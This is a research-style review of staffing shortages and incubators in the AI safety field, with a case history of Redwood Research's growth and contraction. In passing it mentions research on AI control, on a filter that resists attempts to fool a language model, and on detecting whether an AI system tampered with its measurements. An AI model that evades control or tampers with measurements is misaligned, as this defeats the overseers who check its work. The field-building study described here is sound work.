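Kairos and Constellation report that many employers get dozens of qualified applicants for a research post, but often only zero to five for other posts, even when hundreds apply. They count applicants as qualified only if they already know the field reasonably well. The figures come from their own hiring and anecdotes from organizations they know.

The gap may partly reflect who has had a chance to prove themselves. There are about 20 fellowships for researchers and seven for everyone else, so a research applicant can often show an employer a fellowship project and a reference from a well-known mentor. An equally able program manager usually has neither, and the employer may not be able to tell that they are qualified.

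Other employers seem to ask for less knowledge of the field. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) reports a survey of people running leading organizations, which he and Benjamin Todd conducted for 80,000 Hours. Chiefs of staff were among the hardest people to find, along with people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. Barnes doesn't say how many respondents named each group, and 80,000 Hours helps employers recruit. Several respondents thought an introductory course or a fellowship could teach a talented person enough about AI safety for jobs outside technical research. If they are right, some applicants Kairos and Constellation consider unqualified could qualify within months.

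Employers also disagree about how good the applicants are. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) reports 25 more interviews by the pair who had collected eight responses about hiring generalists. One organization had received 670 applications for one special projects post. A hiring manager said that rounds regularly produced at least 20 people who seemed ready to advance. But one recruiter had met applicants who could not talk about the experience on their résumés, and another organization found that people with impressive operations careers did surprisingly badly in work trials. Eighteen of the 25 interviewees were professionals trying to enter the field, so the study is better evidence of what candidates go through than of whether employers were right to reject them.

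### Hundreds of applicants and no hire

If an organization advertises for a program manager, receives 670 applications and hires nobody, it may conclude that good program managers are scarce. It would be right if hardly any of the applicants could do the job even after some training. But AI tools have made applying so easy that a large number of applications is no longer much evidence of many serious candidates.

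The organization may instead be asking for too much. Five interviewees from other professions described advertisements that seemed to combine all of an employer's unmet needs in one job. Good event managers, bookkeepers and writers may all be easy to find, but one person who is good at all three jobs is not. Splitting the job, or teaching the new employee about AI safety after hiring them, would end the shortage.

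Poor screening can produce the same result. *New talent is coming to AI safety* gives estimates of 30 seconds to about five minutes for the time employers spend on each applicant, so screening all 670 would take between six and 56 hours. Suppose that 20 of the applicants could do the job well, and that reviewers pass half of those 20 and 5 percent of the others. The shortlist then has ten able people and about 33 who are unsuitable. About three-quarters of the people the employer interviews are disappointing, and it doesn't know that it has rejected ten others who could do the job well.

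Adding stages can make this worse. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. If each stage wrongly rejects one able candidate in ten, 43 percent of able candidates pass all eight. If each wrongly rejects one in five, only 17 percent do, or about three of the original 20. Some of those three will have taken other jobs by the eighth month.

Candidates gave other reasons to doubt the screening. In eight accounts, interviewers were still learning how to judge the kind of work they were hiring for. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that mostly tested whether a candidate had attended the right events or knew the right vocabulary. A reader with more than 20 years in public health had heard from several people that former government employees are too rigid for AI safety.

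Some employers would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. This may be sensible in an organization of five, where one bad colleague can take up much of the founder's week. A reader who had worked in financial services said that employers there accept some bad hires as normal and worry more about unfilled posts. An AI safety organization that expects dangerous AI within a few years has more reason than a bank to consider what it loses by leaving a post empty.

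There is also some evidence that suitable people exist outside the usual networks. De Santis reports that about half of the people hired through 80,000 Hours' searches were never in its database of candidates. This may only mean that the database is small, but an employer that relied on it would have thought these people did not exist.

An employer could test which explanation is correct by asking experienced program managers from outside the field to judge a sample of rejected applications, then giving the best 20 applicants a paid week of work. If nearly all did badly, the shortage would look real. If several did well, the employer would know that its screening or requirements were the problem. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

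### Other signs of a shortage

A shortage should also affect vacancies, pay and the use of grants.

| Sign of a shortage | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| Vacancies last longer than those for researchers | Accounts of posts open for months, but no comparison |
| Pay rises faster than it does for researchers | Individual salary offers, but no figures over time |
| Organizations refuse or return money because they lack staff | No count of cases |
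| People fill posts that do not suit them | A few accounts |
| Few applicants can do the job | Employers' estimates, which conflict |

Pay would be especially informative, because employers who badly needed chiefs of staff would bid against each other and salaries would rise. Individual offers can't show whether that has happened. De Santis reports that 80,000 Hours was offering £112,000 to £130,000 in London in 2026 for someone to run its candidate database, and OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* lists a base salary of $220,000 to $300,000 for a grantmaker. To detect a shortage, one would need to know what the same employers paid for the same posts two years earlier, and how much researchers' pay rose over the same period.

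Nonprofits may also hold salaries down despite a shortage, because they worry about donors or about fairness among staff. Suppose an experienced head of operations can earn $250,000 at a software company and an AI safety organization offers $130,000. The organization will have trouble filling the post, but it can't tell whether such people are scarce until it offers more. According to Zurek's review, technical posts in the field typically pay better, so low pay could plausibly explain why operations posts are hard to fill.

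Unsuitable appointments are harder to count than vacancies. As Zurek points out, a researcher who takes over an organization out of duty fills the post, so outsiders don't see a problem. A survey could ask managers whether they would return to research if someone else could take the job.

#### Job advertisements

Job advertisements are the largest set of data, but they measure only demand. Weronika Zurek (2026) examined 3,654 jobs in AI safety and security that 80,000 Hours listed between March 2023 and March 2026. Each job had one or more labels for the main skills it required. Research appeared on 43 percent, operations on 19 percent and management on 14 percent. The operations figure is probably too high because the label also covered strategy until mid-2024. A rough correction lowers it to 15 percent.

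She also found 349 advertisements for leaders, such as directors, heads of department and founders. More than half were labeled management and more than a third operations, while only 9 percent were labeled research. This suggests that many organizations want experienced managers at the top, though a director may need some knowledge of research even if it isn't one of the main skills.

A post usually appears once in these data, whether it takes a week or a year to fill. But if an employer advertises it again after a failed hiring round, the analysis would count it twice. Someone with access to the job board could use these repeats to measure scarcity, by comparing how often employers readvertise operations and research posts.

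Trends in the total number of advertisements are also weak evidence of scarcity. According to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), the number rose throughout 2023, leveled off in 2024 and reached a record in January 2025. More advertisements mean that employers wanted more staff, but not that they had trouble finding them.

Advertised posts lean toward experienced people. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 posts open at eight organizations on June 17, 2026. Forty-six percent had an explicitly senior title, and only 6 percent, or about four posts, were open to people starting their careers. This fits the common complaint about a lack of senior staff, but eight organizations on one day are a small sample, and the headline figures do not separate research posts from others.

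### Counting researchers and everyone else

Published counts give different ratios of researchers to the people who manage and support them. If the counts agreed on a ratio as high as 3,000 to 50, the shortage would be clear without a survey.

| Estimate | Research or direct work | Other staff | Who the other staff are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, around the start of 2023 | About 400 | About 800 | People in complementary roles, such as support staff |
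| *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* | About 620 | About 490 | People at policy, governance and advocacy organizations |
| Kairos and Constellation, 2026 | A few thousand | A few hundred | People in non-research roles |

80,000 Hours combined three earlier methods of estimating how many people worked directly on catastrophic risks from AI, about three-quarters of them in technical research. It then used the share of researchers among people in a database of AI safety organizations to estimate how many worked in other roles. The 90 percent range for that number was two to 2,357. The work took about two days, and 80,000 Hours was open about the uncertainty.

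The 2025 count doesn't show how many people work in operations, because it classifies organizations by subject rather than people by job. It counts 31 people at METR as technical, which is close to METR's entire staff, including operations. It also treats MATS and Constellation as technical research groups and lists Apart Research twice, once with ten people and once with 40. Readers pointed out that the count misses much safety research at universities and elsewhere. One reader, who works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people counted there worked on relevant questions.

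Kairos and Constellation do not explain how they got their numbers. Todd also believes that thousands of people, rather than tens of thousands, work on the risk of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. He bases this on his knowledge of the organizations, and says that newer estimates commissioned by 80,000 Hours have not been published.

The sources probably counted different people, since the field is unlikely to have gone from two supporting staff per direct worker to one for every ten researchers in about three years. But the choice of estimate affects how to interpret the job advertisements. If only a tenth of the workforce does anything other than research, operations has a surprisingly large share of the advertisements, which would fit a shortage or high turnover. If two-thirds of the workforce is in supporting roles, the share is surprisingly small.

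METR lists seven operations staff and 25 technical staff, which is a rough guide to what one organization needs. If all 3,000 researchers worked in independent organizations, the field would need 840 operations staff at that ratio, far more than "a few hundred". But many work for universities and large companies, which handle payroll and provide offices themselves. If only 1,000 work in independent organizations, the field needs 280 operations staff and may already have them.

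The imbalance in fellowships is also smaller relative to the size of the workforce. If there are 3,000 researchers and 300 other staff, which are round numbers within the range Kairos and Constellation give, research fellowships will train 67 to 83 people in 2026 for every 100 researchers, and other fellowships will train 100 for every 100 non-research staff. However, the number of places matters less than the number of people who take up the work. Kairos and Constellation say that most people in the largest program for field-builders still plan to do research, and that the main field-building programs lead to only five to ten hires a year.

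### How strong is the evidence for each shortage?

#### Founders

The evidence that founders are scarce is weak. For her review in spring 2026, Zurek looked for everything published on hiring in the field in roughly the previous three years. She found anecdotes and arguments about a lack of founders, but no solid evidence. She also found no incubator (a program that helps people start organizations) that had reported a scarcity of promising founders. She guessed that a few tens of organizations start each year. Her hunch was that the field could use more founders, but she thought it might equally have enough founders and too little support for them. She had been in AI safety for only four months, though more experienced readers helped her.

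Kidd's argument in *AI safety undervalues founders* relies on growth rates and his own experience, which can't show how many able people would start an organization if asked. The MATS interviews can't show this either, because MATS deliberately left founding largely out of its 2024 study and employers rarely need another founder. One reader compared asking employers about Connectors to asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

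The best evidence is lukeprog's report that money was available but founders did not apply for it, which is close to a failed search. People may not have known about the offer, though, or may have wanted to build something else. Some rejected applicants also start their own organizations. Among the professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety*, five had begun to build something independently and three were considering it, but nobody has assessed how good their projects are.

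#### Managers

The evidence that research leads are scarce is moderate. Teichman's interviewees were in a position to know whether their senior researchers had time for more staff, and Anthropic's interpretability team had independently described a similar problem in 2024. The main weakness is that nobody has published how many people each lead supervises or how many hours it takes. Leads may also be too busy because their employer has given them work that someone else could do.

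The case for a general shortage of research managers is weaker. In 2024, MATS found strong demand among growing organizations but also plenty of suitable people outside the field. Employers can also widen their choice of candidates by separating managing people from leading research. Google DeepMind and several growing organizations had done so, according to the 2024 study that estimated how many people a manager makes room for.

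#### Operations staff

There is moderate evidence of a shortage of senior operations staff who know about AI safety. Barnes heard from 38 leaders that chiefs of staff were hard to find, and Kairos and Constellation reached a similar conclusion from their own hiring. Zurek, drawing on five unpublished interviews with senior operations professionals, describes a market in which junior people are committed to the field and experienced people have little commitment to it, while employers want both experience and commitment. These sources overlap and several of them recruit or train staff, but they used different methods. They don't show how much of the difficulty would remain if employers paid more, screened better or taught new staff about AI safety.

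The evidence of scarcity is weak for junior posts, because many people apply and employers complain mostly that applicants lack experience and knowledge of the field. There is hardly any evidence of a shortage in hard operations, such as finance, law or payroll. Field-building is the hardest case to judge. Zurek argues that almost nobody outside AI safety has done this work, so employers can't simply recruit experienced people from another profession. But at most a few hundred people do it now, so a handful of good hires could noticeably ease a shortage.

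## Do incubators create organizations that would not otherwise exist?

Incubators help people find a co-founder, a plan and their first funding. Several now serve AI safety, and most publish figures for the organizations, participants or money that have passed through them. An incubator caused an organization to exist only if the founders would not have started it had the incubator turned them away.

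### Who gets in and what they get

Catalyze Impact is a nonprofit incubator for people who may have an idea but nobody to start an organization with. In 2023 it proposed bringing together up to 20 researchers and entrepreneurs for three months. They would do assignments together to see who worked well together, then present their plans to donors. The advertisement for the pilot, *AI Safety Incubation Program*, also offered mentors and a stipend for those who asked. Catalyze Impact's donors typically give a new nonprofit about $50,000 to $300,000 and consider three to six proposals a round, according to its *AI Safety Seed Funding Network*.

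BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, asks for a much smaller commitment. According to BlueDot's *Incubator Week*, two people who already know each other spend five days in San Francisco working on a real problem, without quitting their jobs. They call experts, test a possible solution and, if they want to continue, pitch for a grant of up to $200,000. They don't need an idea in advance. BlueDot tells applicants without a partner that they have probably already met their future co-founder, which is almost the opposite of Catalyze's approach.

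Mike McCormick, a former venture capitalist, founded Halcyon Futures to persuade leaders who have succeeded at something else to work on the risks of advanced AI. Halcyon makes grants, advises people on changing careers, and incubates nonprofits and companies. Notes to an episode of The Delphi Podcast cite the startup Goodfire as an example of its career grants leading into interpretability research. Halcyon also mentors MATS fellows. MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* says that fellows who want to build a product or an organization should bring strong technical skills and a rough idea, but not a polished pitch.

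Some programs mainly serve companies. *Founder Toolkit* lists Seldon Lab, which runs a 12-week program in San Francisco for companies at the earliest stage of raising money. Entrepreneur First's def/acc program backs many kinds of defensive technology, so some of its companies may have little to do with AI safety. Fifty Years, an investment firm, helps scientists and engineers become founders through its 5050 program. Fifty Years' *Build an Aligned AI Future* describes five AI companies the firm would like to back and announces a new cohort for March 2026.

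Surplus opened applications in June 2026 for a three-month program for software startups. Austin Chen, who runs it through the nonprofit Manifund, planned to take 10 to 20 founders and spend about $100,000 on each, though he had not yet raised the money. He prefers companies to nonprofits because companies have to sell something people value. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong questioned whether this would work for public writing, one of the areas Chen wants to support. Habryka had worked on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the future of AI that had made no money.

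Constellation, whose Berkeley building houses more than 25 organizations, helps founders at a later stage. Its Founders Residency will give three to six teams free desks for six months from January 2027, along with an adviser and introductions to possible funders and employees. The residency offers no classes, funding or payroll services. Founders must already have a plan that they have tested with people who know the subject, and Constellation expects most of them to have funding from elsewhere.

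Kairos and Constellation created the Generator Residency, which takes individuals, because they thought ambitious junior people were taking research fellowships for lack of a good way into other work. Its first cohort brought 27 people to Berkeley in summer 2026. According to Kairos and Constellation's *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, one resident was building a shared directory of job candidates, and another had interviewed more than ten managers and was testing a course for new managers. At least three worked for organizations, two as chiefs of staff and one on recruitment and strategy at METR. The residency may therefore supply managers and operations staff as much as founders.

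Fewer incubators have served policy groups and other non-technical projects. Talos Network is testing an incubator for AI policy organizations in Europe. Kairos, which has $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work, plans to open an incubator called Kairos Labs in early 2027. It says existing incubators leave a large gap in support for non-technical projects whose founders know the field well. Kairos has an interest in finding such a gap, but its claim is consistent with Catalyze's pilot, in which only about two of the 11 organizations were clearly non-technical.

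| Program | Whom it takes | Money for founders | Output so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyze Impact's pilot | Researchers and entrepreneurs | Stipend on request, introductions to donors | 11 organizations |
| BlueDot's Incubator Week | Pairs who know each other | Grants of up to $200,000 | 50 participants and more than $10 million in outside funding |
| Halcyon Futures | Accomplished leaders | Grants and investments | More than 20 organizations and $300 million in later funding |
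| Fifty Years' 5050 | Scientists and engineers | Possible investment | 78 companies, across all subjects |
| Surplus | Software founders | About $100,000 each | First cohort due to start in July 2026 |
| Founders Residency | Teams with a tested plan | None | Starts in January 2027 |
| Generator Residency | Individual generalists | Stipend and project budget | 27 residents |

The organizers supplied all these figures. Halcyon's come from McCormick, cover its first two years, and appear in Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*, an entry in a directory of investors. Funding averages about $15 million per organization, but one or two large companies could account for most of it. BlueDot counts participants and funding but not organizations, so its funding total could be spread across three groups or 20.

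### Catalyze's pilot

Catalyze has published more detail than the other incubators, including the targets it set beforehand. It originally wanted $635,000, nearly half of it for participants' accommodation and stipends. By mid-2024 it had raised about $130,000, enough for a smaller program.

Ryan Kidd of MATS, an unpaid adviser to the incubator Catalyze, gave it $15,000 in 2023. He disclosed that many participants would probably be MATS alumni and that the program hoped to use an office he had co-founded. He was concerned that two of the three organizers had little experience founding or growing organizations, and that the field might not have enough senior researchers to lead many new ones. He recommended a small trial first, which is roughly what Catalyze ran.

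The pilot lasted from November 2024 to February 2025, starting online and finishing in London. More than 200 people applied, and 11 organizations took part. Eight were nonprofits or expected to become nonprofits, and three were companies.

| Target in the original plan | Results Catalyze published in 2025 |
|---|---|
| At least 30% of the organizations each raise more than $1 million within a year | Nearly $190,000, $110,000 and $15,000 for three examples |
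| At least three in five participants find a co-founder and still work with them four months later | No figure |
| Good research within two years, such as four papers at leading conferences | Too early |
| More than 80% of participants would recommend the program | 85% said the London phase was at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done |
| Participants make an average of 20 useful contacts | No figure |

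#### Money

Four of the 11 organizations would have had to raise more than $1 million each to meet the funding target. When Catalyze Impact introduced the 11 to donors, only TamperSec, which makes hardware to protect AI chips from tampering, was asking for that much. Netholabs, which studies how to emulate whole brains, was looking for investors but gave no figure. The other nine wanted between $50,000 and about $700,000 for their next stage of work, so most were not trying to meet the target yet.

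At least two of the three examples were still far short of their fundraising goals. Luthien, which develops tools for AI control, wanted $500,000 and got nearly $190,000 through Catalyze's donors. Wiser Human, which tests safeguards on AI systems, wanted $400,000 and got $15,000. Catalyze published these figures only a few months after the pilot, and the organizations may have raised much more since. Luthien's founder said that within three months of finishing the program, he had enough funding for over a year.

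Catalyze set that target for a program with a far larger budget, so it would be unfair to call the pilot a failure for missing it. But the target shows what Catalyze hoped an incubator could do, and nothing it published in 2025 suggests that the pilot came close to that.

#### Co-founders

Catalyze's main service is finding people a co-founder, yet seven of the 11 organizations listed only one founder at the end. Nine of the 16 founders (56 percent) had a co-founder, and some of those nine may have met their co-founders before the program.

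Two of the others, Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau, each had an organization on the list, and both wanted to use AI to automate safety research. They later founded Coordinal Research together, and Mehta credits Catalyze's matching. Counting them raises the share to 69 percent, which would pass the target if the pairs met through the program and stayed together. But the calculation leaves out participants who founded nothing, and including them would lower the share.

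#### Which of the 11 have lasted?

If Coordinal replaced its founders' separate projects, at most ten of the 11 projects remained within months of the pilot. Another, the AI Leadership Collective, seems to have changed direction. It had planned a fellowship for employees of leading AI companies, but one of its founders, Cecilia Callas, later described her work as an AI safety communications project with seed funding.

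Luthien and Wiser Human were also active and raising money in 2025. That September, Catalyze Impact wrote that the 11 organizations "now work on challenges from AI control tooling to hardware security". It did not say how each was doing and still counted 11 despite the merger, so its published results don't show how many survived to the end of 2026.

Counting surviving organizations is a poor way to measure an incubator's success, because it leaves out the value of finding out early that a plan won't work. Two people who learn this in eight weeks and return to useful jobs have lost little. BlueDot's program is partly a way to find this out in five days.

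### Would the founders have done it anyway?

Some of the 11 organizations would have existed without Catalyze. TamperSec had been working full-time since September 2024, two months before the pilot began, and had three other backers, including Entrepreneur First's def/acc. Netholabs probably also started before the pilot, since it had working equipment and was planning its third animal research facility by the time the pilot ended.

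Other founders describe a larger effect. Mehta said he could not imagine Coordinal existing without Catalyze, and Luthien's founder said he had arrived with no idea how to build a company or a nonprofit. Callas, however, said that the program made her and her co-founder more successful "and much more quickly", which suggests that they might have started something anyway. Catalyze chose which founders to quote, so these testimonials probably come from the people who were most pleased.

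#### Eleven months

Catalyze asked participants how much time its program had saved them, and their answers averaged about 11 months. In September 2025, it reported that the program "either enabled the founding of their organization or accelerated their progress" by that much.

An average saving of about 11 months can hide very different experiences. For example, ten people could have saved six months each and one person five years. A founder who would never have started their organization without Catalyze cannot give a meaningful estimate of the time saved.

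Participants also had to guess what they would have done without the program. Someone who had struggled for a year beforehand may assume they would have kept struggling, even though they might have met a co-founder at a conference a month later. Participants also liked the organizers and still hoped for introductions to donors, so they had little reason to answer "none".

If the estimate is right, the program mostly brought forward organizations that would have been founded anyway. Saving a founder 11 months could still be very valuable, especially if dangerous AI is only a few years away. But if AI safety gets five organizations in 2025 that it would otherwise have got in 2026, it gains about five organization-years of work rather than five permanent additions.

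#### What founders give up

Catalyze listed among its risks that participants' time and donors' money might do more good elsewhere. If a researcher leaves METR to start a one-person organization, the field gains an organization, but METR loses a researcher and no additional person is working on AI safety. The gain is much larger if the founder would otherwise have built advertising software. Similarly, a grant to Luthien adds less if the donor would otherwise have given the money to another AI safety organization.

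Halcyon's model could do well by this measure, because an executive who has never worked on AI risk takes nothing away from the field by joining it. But such executives often have the contacts to raise money without help, so McCormick's $300 million is weak evidence that Halcyon was necessary.

The Founders Residency cannot be credited with creating organizations, because its founders must already have settled on one. Constellation asks whether six months in its building would "materially change" what the organization can do. That is a more modest effect than creating an organization, but it is no easier to check.

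Funders probably have the strongest claim to creating an organization that would not otherwise exist when they persuade someone to start a project that person was not planning, as Coefficient Giving sometimes does. lukeprog believes this has worked very well several times, but says it takes much more staff time than waiting for applications. Even without the funder's persuasion, someone else might have met the same need a year later.

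#### Several programs, one organization

Founders often join more than one program. Mehta, Thibodeau and the founder of Luthien all went through MATS before Catalyze, so MATS could count them as alumni who became founders, while Catalyze counts their organizations as its own. Kidd acknowledged in 2023 that funders might judge MATS by its alumni's achievements.

This overlap is likely to grow. Constellation allows residents to take part in other incubators and in Project Tailwind, for which Coefficient Giving is arranging pitch days and workshops with partners. A pair of founders could meet at MATS, spend a week with BlueDot, win a Project Tailwind grant and move into Constellation's building. If all four programs reported the resulting organization, adding up their reports would count it four times.

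### What a fair comparison would look like

Catalyze turned away most of its applicants. Those who narrowly missed a place would make a useful comparison group, because they also wanted to found an AI safety organization and were nearly as promising as those admitted. If they were almost as likely as participants to be running one two years later, the program probably added little.

*The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2018) applies this idea to Start-Up Chile, a government program that gave young companies cash and shared office space and selected some of them for entrepreneurship training. Judges scored the candidates at each stage, and the study compares companies just above the cut-off with those just below. These companies should be very similar, so a sudden difference in later performance at the cut-off is probably due to the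 program.

There was no evidence that cash and office space helped on their own, but companies that also received the training performed significantly better. The comparison is most informative about companies near the selection cutoff. It provides little evidence about the best applicants, who might have succeeded without help.

*Do Accelerators Work? If So, How?* (Hallen, Cohen and Bingham, 2020) compared companies that joined American accelerators with similar companies that did not, including some that nearly got in. Many of the accelerators helped, but not all. The paper concluded that the benefit came largely from intensive early advice from many people, and could not be explained just by accelerators choosing good companies or improving their reputations.

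These studies make it plausible that incubators can improve new organizations, and they suggest that advice matters more than office space and funding. That is encouraging for Catalyze, whose participants praised its weekly sessions with mentors. The implications for the Founders Residency are less clear. Constellation provides desks but no classes, though residents work near researchers and founders who can give the kind of advice that Hallen and colleagues thought was important.

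Neither study is about AI safety, and both measure success mainly in commercial terms, such as money raised. They also cover companies that already existed or had at least applied as companies, so they are better evidence of whether a program helps an organization grow than of whether it persuades a researcher to start one.

An AI safety incubator could copy the method, but a single cohort is too small to show whether the program made a difference. Suppose it admits ten founders and compares them with the ten applicants who just missed out. Two years later, five of the admitted founders run an organization, against three of the others. Even if the program had no effect and everyone had a 40 percent chance of running an organization, the admitted group would lead by two or more about one time in four.

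Several incubators would have to combine their results over a period of years. They would need to keep their rankings of applicants, ask permission to track the applicants they reject, and agree on what counts as an organization. Talent Commons, the directory Kairos is building for applicants and participants across the field, could make this easier. Kairos already hopes it will help track the effects of training programs.

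### Charity Entrepreneurship's method

Catalyze Impact says it modeled its early plans on Charity Entrepreneurship, now called Ambitious Impact, which has launched dozens of charities since 2018, mostly in global health and animal welfare. One of them, the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, persuades governments to regulate lead paint. Ambitious Impact estimates that about two in five of its charities come to match the best in their fields and that roughly one in five closes. Like Catalyze, it has difficulty showing what its founders would have done without it.

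The two incubators differ in how they choose what to build. Charity Entrepreneurship's researchers first look for an intervention with good evidence behind it, then find two people to carry it out. Its founders can be new to the subject because those researchers have already done much of the thinking. Catalyze asks researchers to bring their own directions and planned to have a panel of experts assess them.

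Charity Entrepreneurship's approach is hard to transfer to AI safety. A charity that vaccinates children can rely on earlier trials and count the vaccinations. No trial shows that a particular research program makes a dangerous AI system less likely, so an AI safety incubator can't give its founders a proven plan. Coefficient Giving's active search for founders is the closest equivalent, but its staff reshape each project around the founder's strengths and views, which implies that the founder still has to supply much of the strategy.

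### Habryka's objection

Habryka thinks most people who want to run an incubator should not. In his 2026 conversation with Chen, he said he had advised about two dozen people against it, usually because they had never produced valuable work of the kind they wanted others to produce. He thinks the startup accelerator Y Combinator succeeded because its founders had built companies themselves. His rule is to start at least one organization of a given type before trying to incubate more.

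He is slightly less worried about inexperienced funders, because bad judgment does more damage in an incubator. A funder makes a yes-or-no decision and can ask others for advice, while an incubator tells people how to run their organizations and shapes their culture.

Habryka also said that he would want an incubator to offer him advice from people who have hired quickly without ruining an organization, negotiated with investors or dealt with two employees whose quarrel threatened to split the staff. Someone who has only read about these problems would be of little use to him. He believes that nearly everyone running an organization around him is improvising.

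Chen mostly agreed. He often hears from students who want to give away the money now coming into the field, and tells them to start projects that others might fund. He argues that he should run Surplus because he has already built the kind of thing he wants to incubate, including Manifund and the Manifest conference. Habryka was tentatively enthusiastic about the plan for that reason.

A better reply to Habryka is that an incubator can rely on other people's experience. Its staff don't need a record in research to introduce co-founders and arrange meetings with donors, and outside mentors can judge the technical plans. Kidd made a similar argument for Catalyze in 2023, saying that one of its organizers had led teams of up to 8,200 people, that two advisers could help choose applicants, and that nobody else was offering to do the job. Hallen and colleagues' finding about the value of advice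 from many people is also consistent with this.

But the staff still decide whom to admit and which mentors to listen to. One of Catalyze's original organizers had co-founded a small AI safety research group, so the team partly met Habryka's standard. In 2025, Catalyze advertised for someone to help make the final admissions decisions and listed having founded an organization as a strong advantage, not a requirement. Nobody has compared AI safety incubators run by experienced founders with those run by others, so the only evidence for Habryka's standard is his own observations and Y Combinator's example.

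Habryka accepts that a good incubator can achieve a great deal. He doubts that Paul Graham, the co-founder of Y Combinator, could have had as much influence by starting any other company. But the same reasoning applies to bad outcomes. Habryka warned Chen that some of the organizations Chen incubates may make the world worse, and that their founders will have good reason to discourage anyone from saying so.

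Catalyze thought it unlikely that it would help organizations that sped up AI more than they made it safer. It planned to reduce this risk by selecting participants who cared about safety and helping them write protective charters. At least one of the 11 had to consider the risk immediately. Thibodeau was building AI agents to do safety research, and he intended to keep some of his tools private, partly because others could misuse them.

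## What happened to organizations that tried to grow?

An incubator's work ends when an organization has founders, a plan and some money. The claim about managers concerns the next few years, when the founders try to grow from five people to 20 or 40. Redwood Research and the Future of Humanity Institute both reached that size and then shrank, and people who worked there have said publicly what they think went wrong. Apollo Research, METR and MATS are still expanding.

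Organizations stop growing for many reasons besides a lack of managers. They may run out of money, their research may disappoint, their host university may stop them from hiring, or staff may leave for better-paid work. Several of these often happen at once, so even insiders disagree about which mattered most.

### Redwood Research

In 2021, Nate Thomas was the chief executive of Redwood, based in Berkeley, California. Buck Shlegeris ran the technical side, and Bill Zito worked on both operations and software engineering. They planned to double the technical staff every six months, a rate that would turn a team of six into 96 in two years.

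Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who joined soon afterwards, discuss what happened instead in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded in 2025. Most of the figures below are theirs, but the October 2021 figure comes from Redwood's leaders at the time, and the spring 2023 figure comes from critics of the organization.

| Date | People at Redwood |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Six or seven |
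| October 2021 | Ten |
| Mid-2022 | About 20, including interns and part-time staff |
| Spring 2023 | About ten researchers |
| Late 2023 | Four full-time staff |
| At its smallest | Two |
| 2025 | 12 full-time staff |

The leaders wanted to expand because money for AI safety was easy to find and talented people were entering the field. The leaders also expected to learn how to manage a large research staff before anyone else did.

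At first, nearly all of Redwood's technical staff worked on one project, a filter meant to reliably stop a language model from continuing a story with someone getting injured. The filter was somewhat harder to fool than one built with standard methods, but far from perfect. Redwood initially overstated the results, then apologized. Shlegeris says he felt pressure to look strong because Redwood was competing with Anthropic for staff.

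In late 2021, Redwood decided the project had gone well enough to split into two teams, one that continued it and one that took up interpretability. A year later, it had developed a way to score explanations of what a model was doing, and well-known explanations scored badly. Shlegeris and Greenblatt lost much of their confidence in the approach.

Redwood lost staff both times it changed direction. People who were excited about interpretability left, and so did everyone working on the filter. Many others had always been temporary. Shlegeris encouraged some departures by telling people that staying would be difficult and might not work out. In late 2023, he and Greenblatt seriously considered closing Redwood and joining AI companies, so they couldn't promise anyone a secure job.

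#### Bad management or bad research?

Replying to critics in 2023, Thomas said growing too fast was Redwood's most important error and had put stress on inexperienced managers. People had repeatedly warned him about it, including a member of Redwood's board. He also thought research output was too low, largely because the organization had the wrong structure and weak management. One person on a short contract reported learning from an automated email that the contract had ended early, and later attributed this to poor communication.

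Shlegeris and Greenblatt put more of the blame on the research. Greenblatt thinks many of Redwood's mistakes in interpretability came from poor judgment about how to direct research, including when to give up on an idea. Shlegeris now thinks Redwood should have started with a one-month project, assuming its first attempt would go badly. He also thinks it basically shouldn't have worked on interpretability at all.

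These explanations are compatible. Thomas also said that Redwood had expanded before it had a clear idea of what kind of research it wanted to produce. Its leaders then had to supervise new people on projects whose value they couldn't yet judge. A good head of personnel might have prevented the automated email, but couldn't have told the leaders that the interpretability work was failing. Redwood seems to have lacked experienced research leads more than research managers or operations staff.

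All three men have reasons to favor their own explanations. Thomas was defending an organization he hoped to improve, and a leader can more easily promise better management than better ideas. Shlegeris and Greenblatt later had their greatest success with a tiny team, which may make the larger staff seem a bigger mistake than it was.

#### What a small team could do

That success was Redwood's first paper on AI control, which two or three people finished in about four months. They had found a convenient set of programming problems to test their methods on. Greenblatt also thinks many projects go faster when a few people take full responsibility, because nobody has to wait for colleagues to finish their parts.

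The follow-up studied AI agents, which take many actions in a row. It took 16 or 17 months, and for some of that time only one person worked on it full-time. Others came and went, and several had little experience. The researchers also started before they had a good test environment, which wasted some of their effort.

Many of the people who worked on the second paper now do similar research productively at Redwood, so some of the extra time went into training them, as Penrose's account of growth would predict. This makes the fourfold difference in time a weaker argument for staying small than it first appears.

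Some projects could not have used a larger team well even with more supervision. When several people joined a project on detecting whether an AI system had tampered with measurements, progress depended on clearing up conceptual confusion, and there wasn't enough for everyone to do.

#### The people Redwood did not hire

Redwood came close to recruiting two experienced researchers, Ethan Perez and Rohin Shah, but Perez went to Anthropic and Shah stayed at Google DeepMind. Shlegeris thinks either would have made the larger staff work far better, partly because Perez would have pushed for short projects with quick results. Greenblatt is less sure, because Perez knew less in 2022 than he does now.

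Their disagreement is probably the most direct evidence that a shortage of senior people affected Redwood. It also suggests that competition from AI companies contributed, although neither man says pay was the deciding factor. A third colleague later left for Anthropic too, leaving only the two of them at Redwood.

#### Growing again

Redwood recovered by hiring people to write about AI safety, supervise MATS fellows and run smaller experiments. By 2025 it had 12 full-time employees, one of whom mostly did independent work, and it planned to grow somewhat over the following six months.

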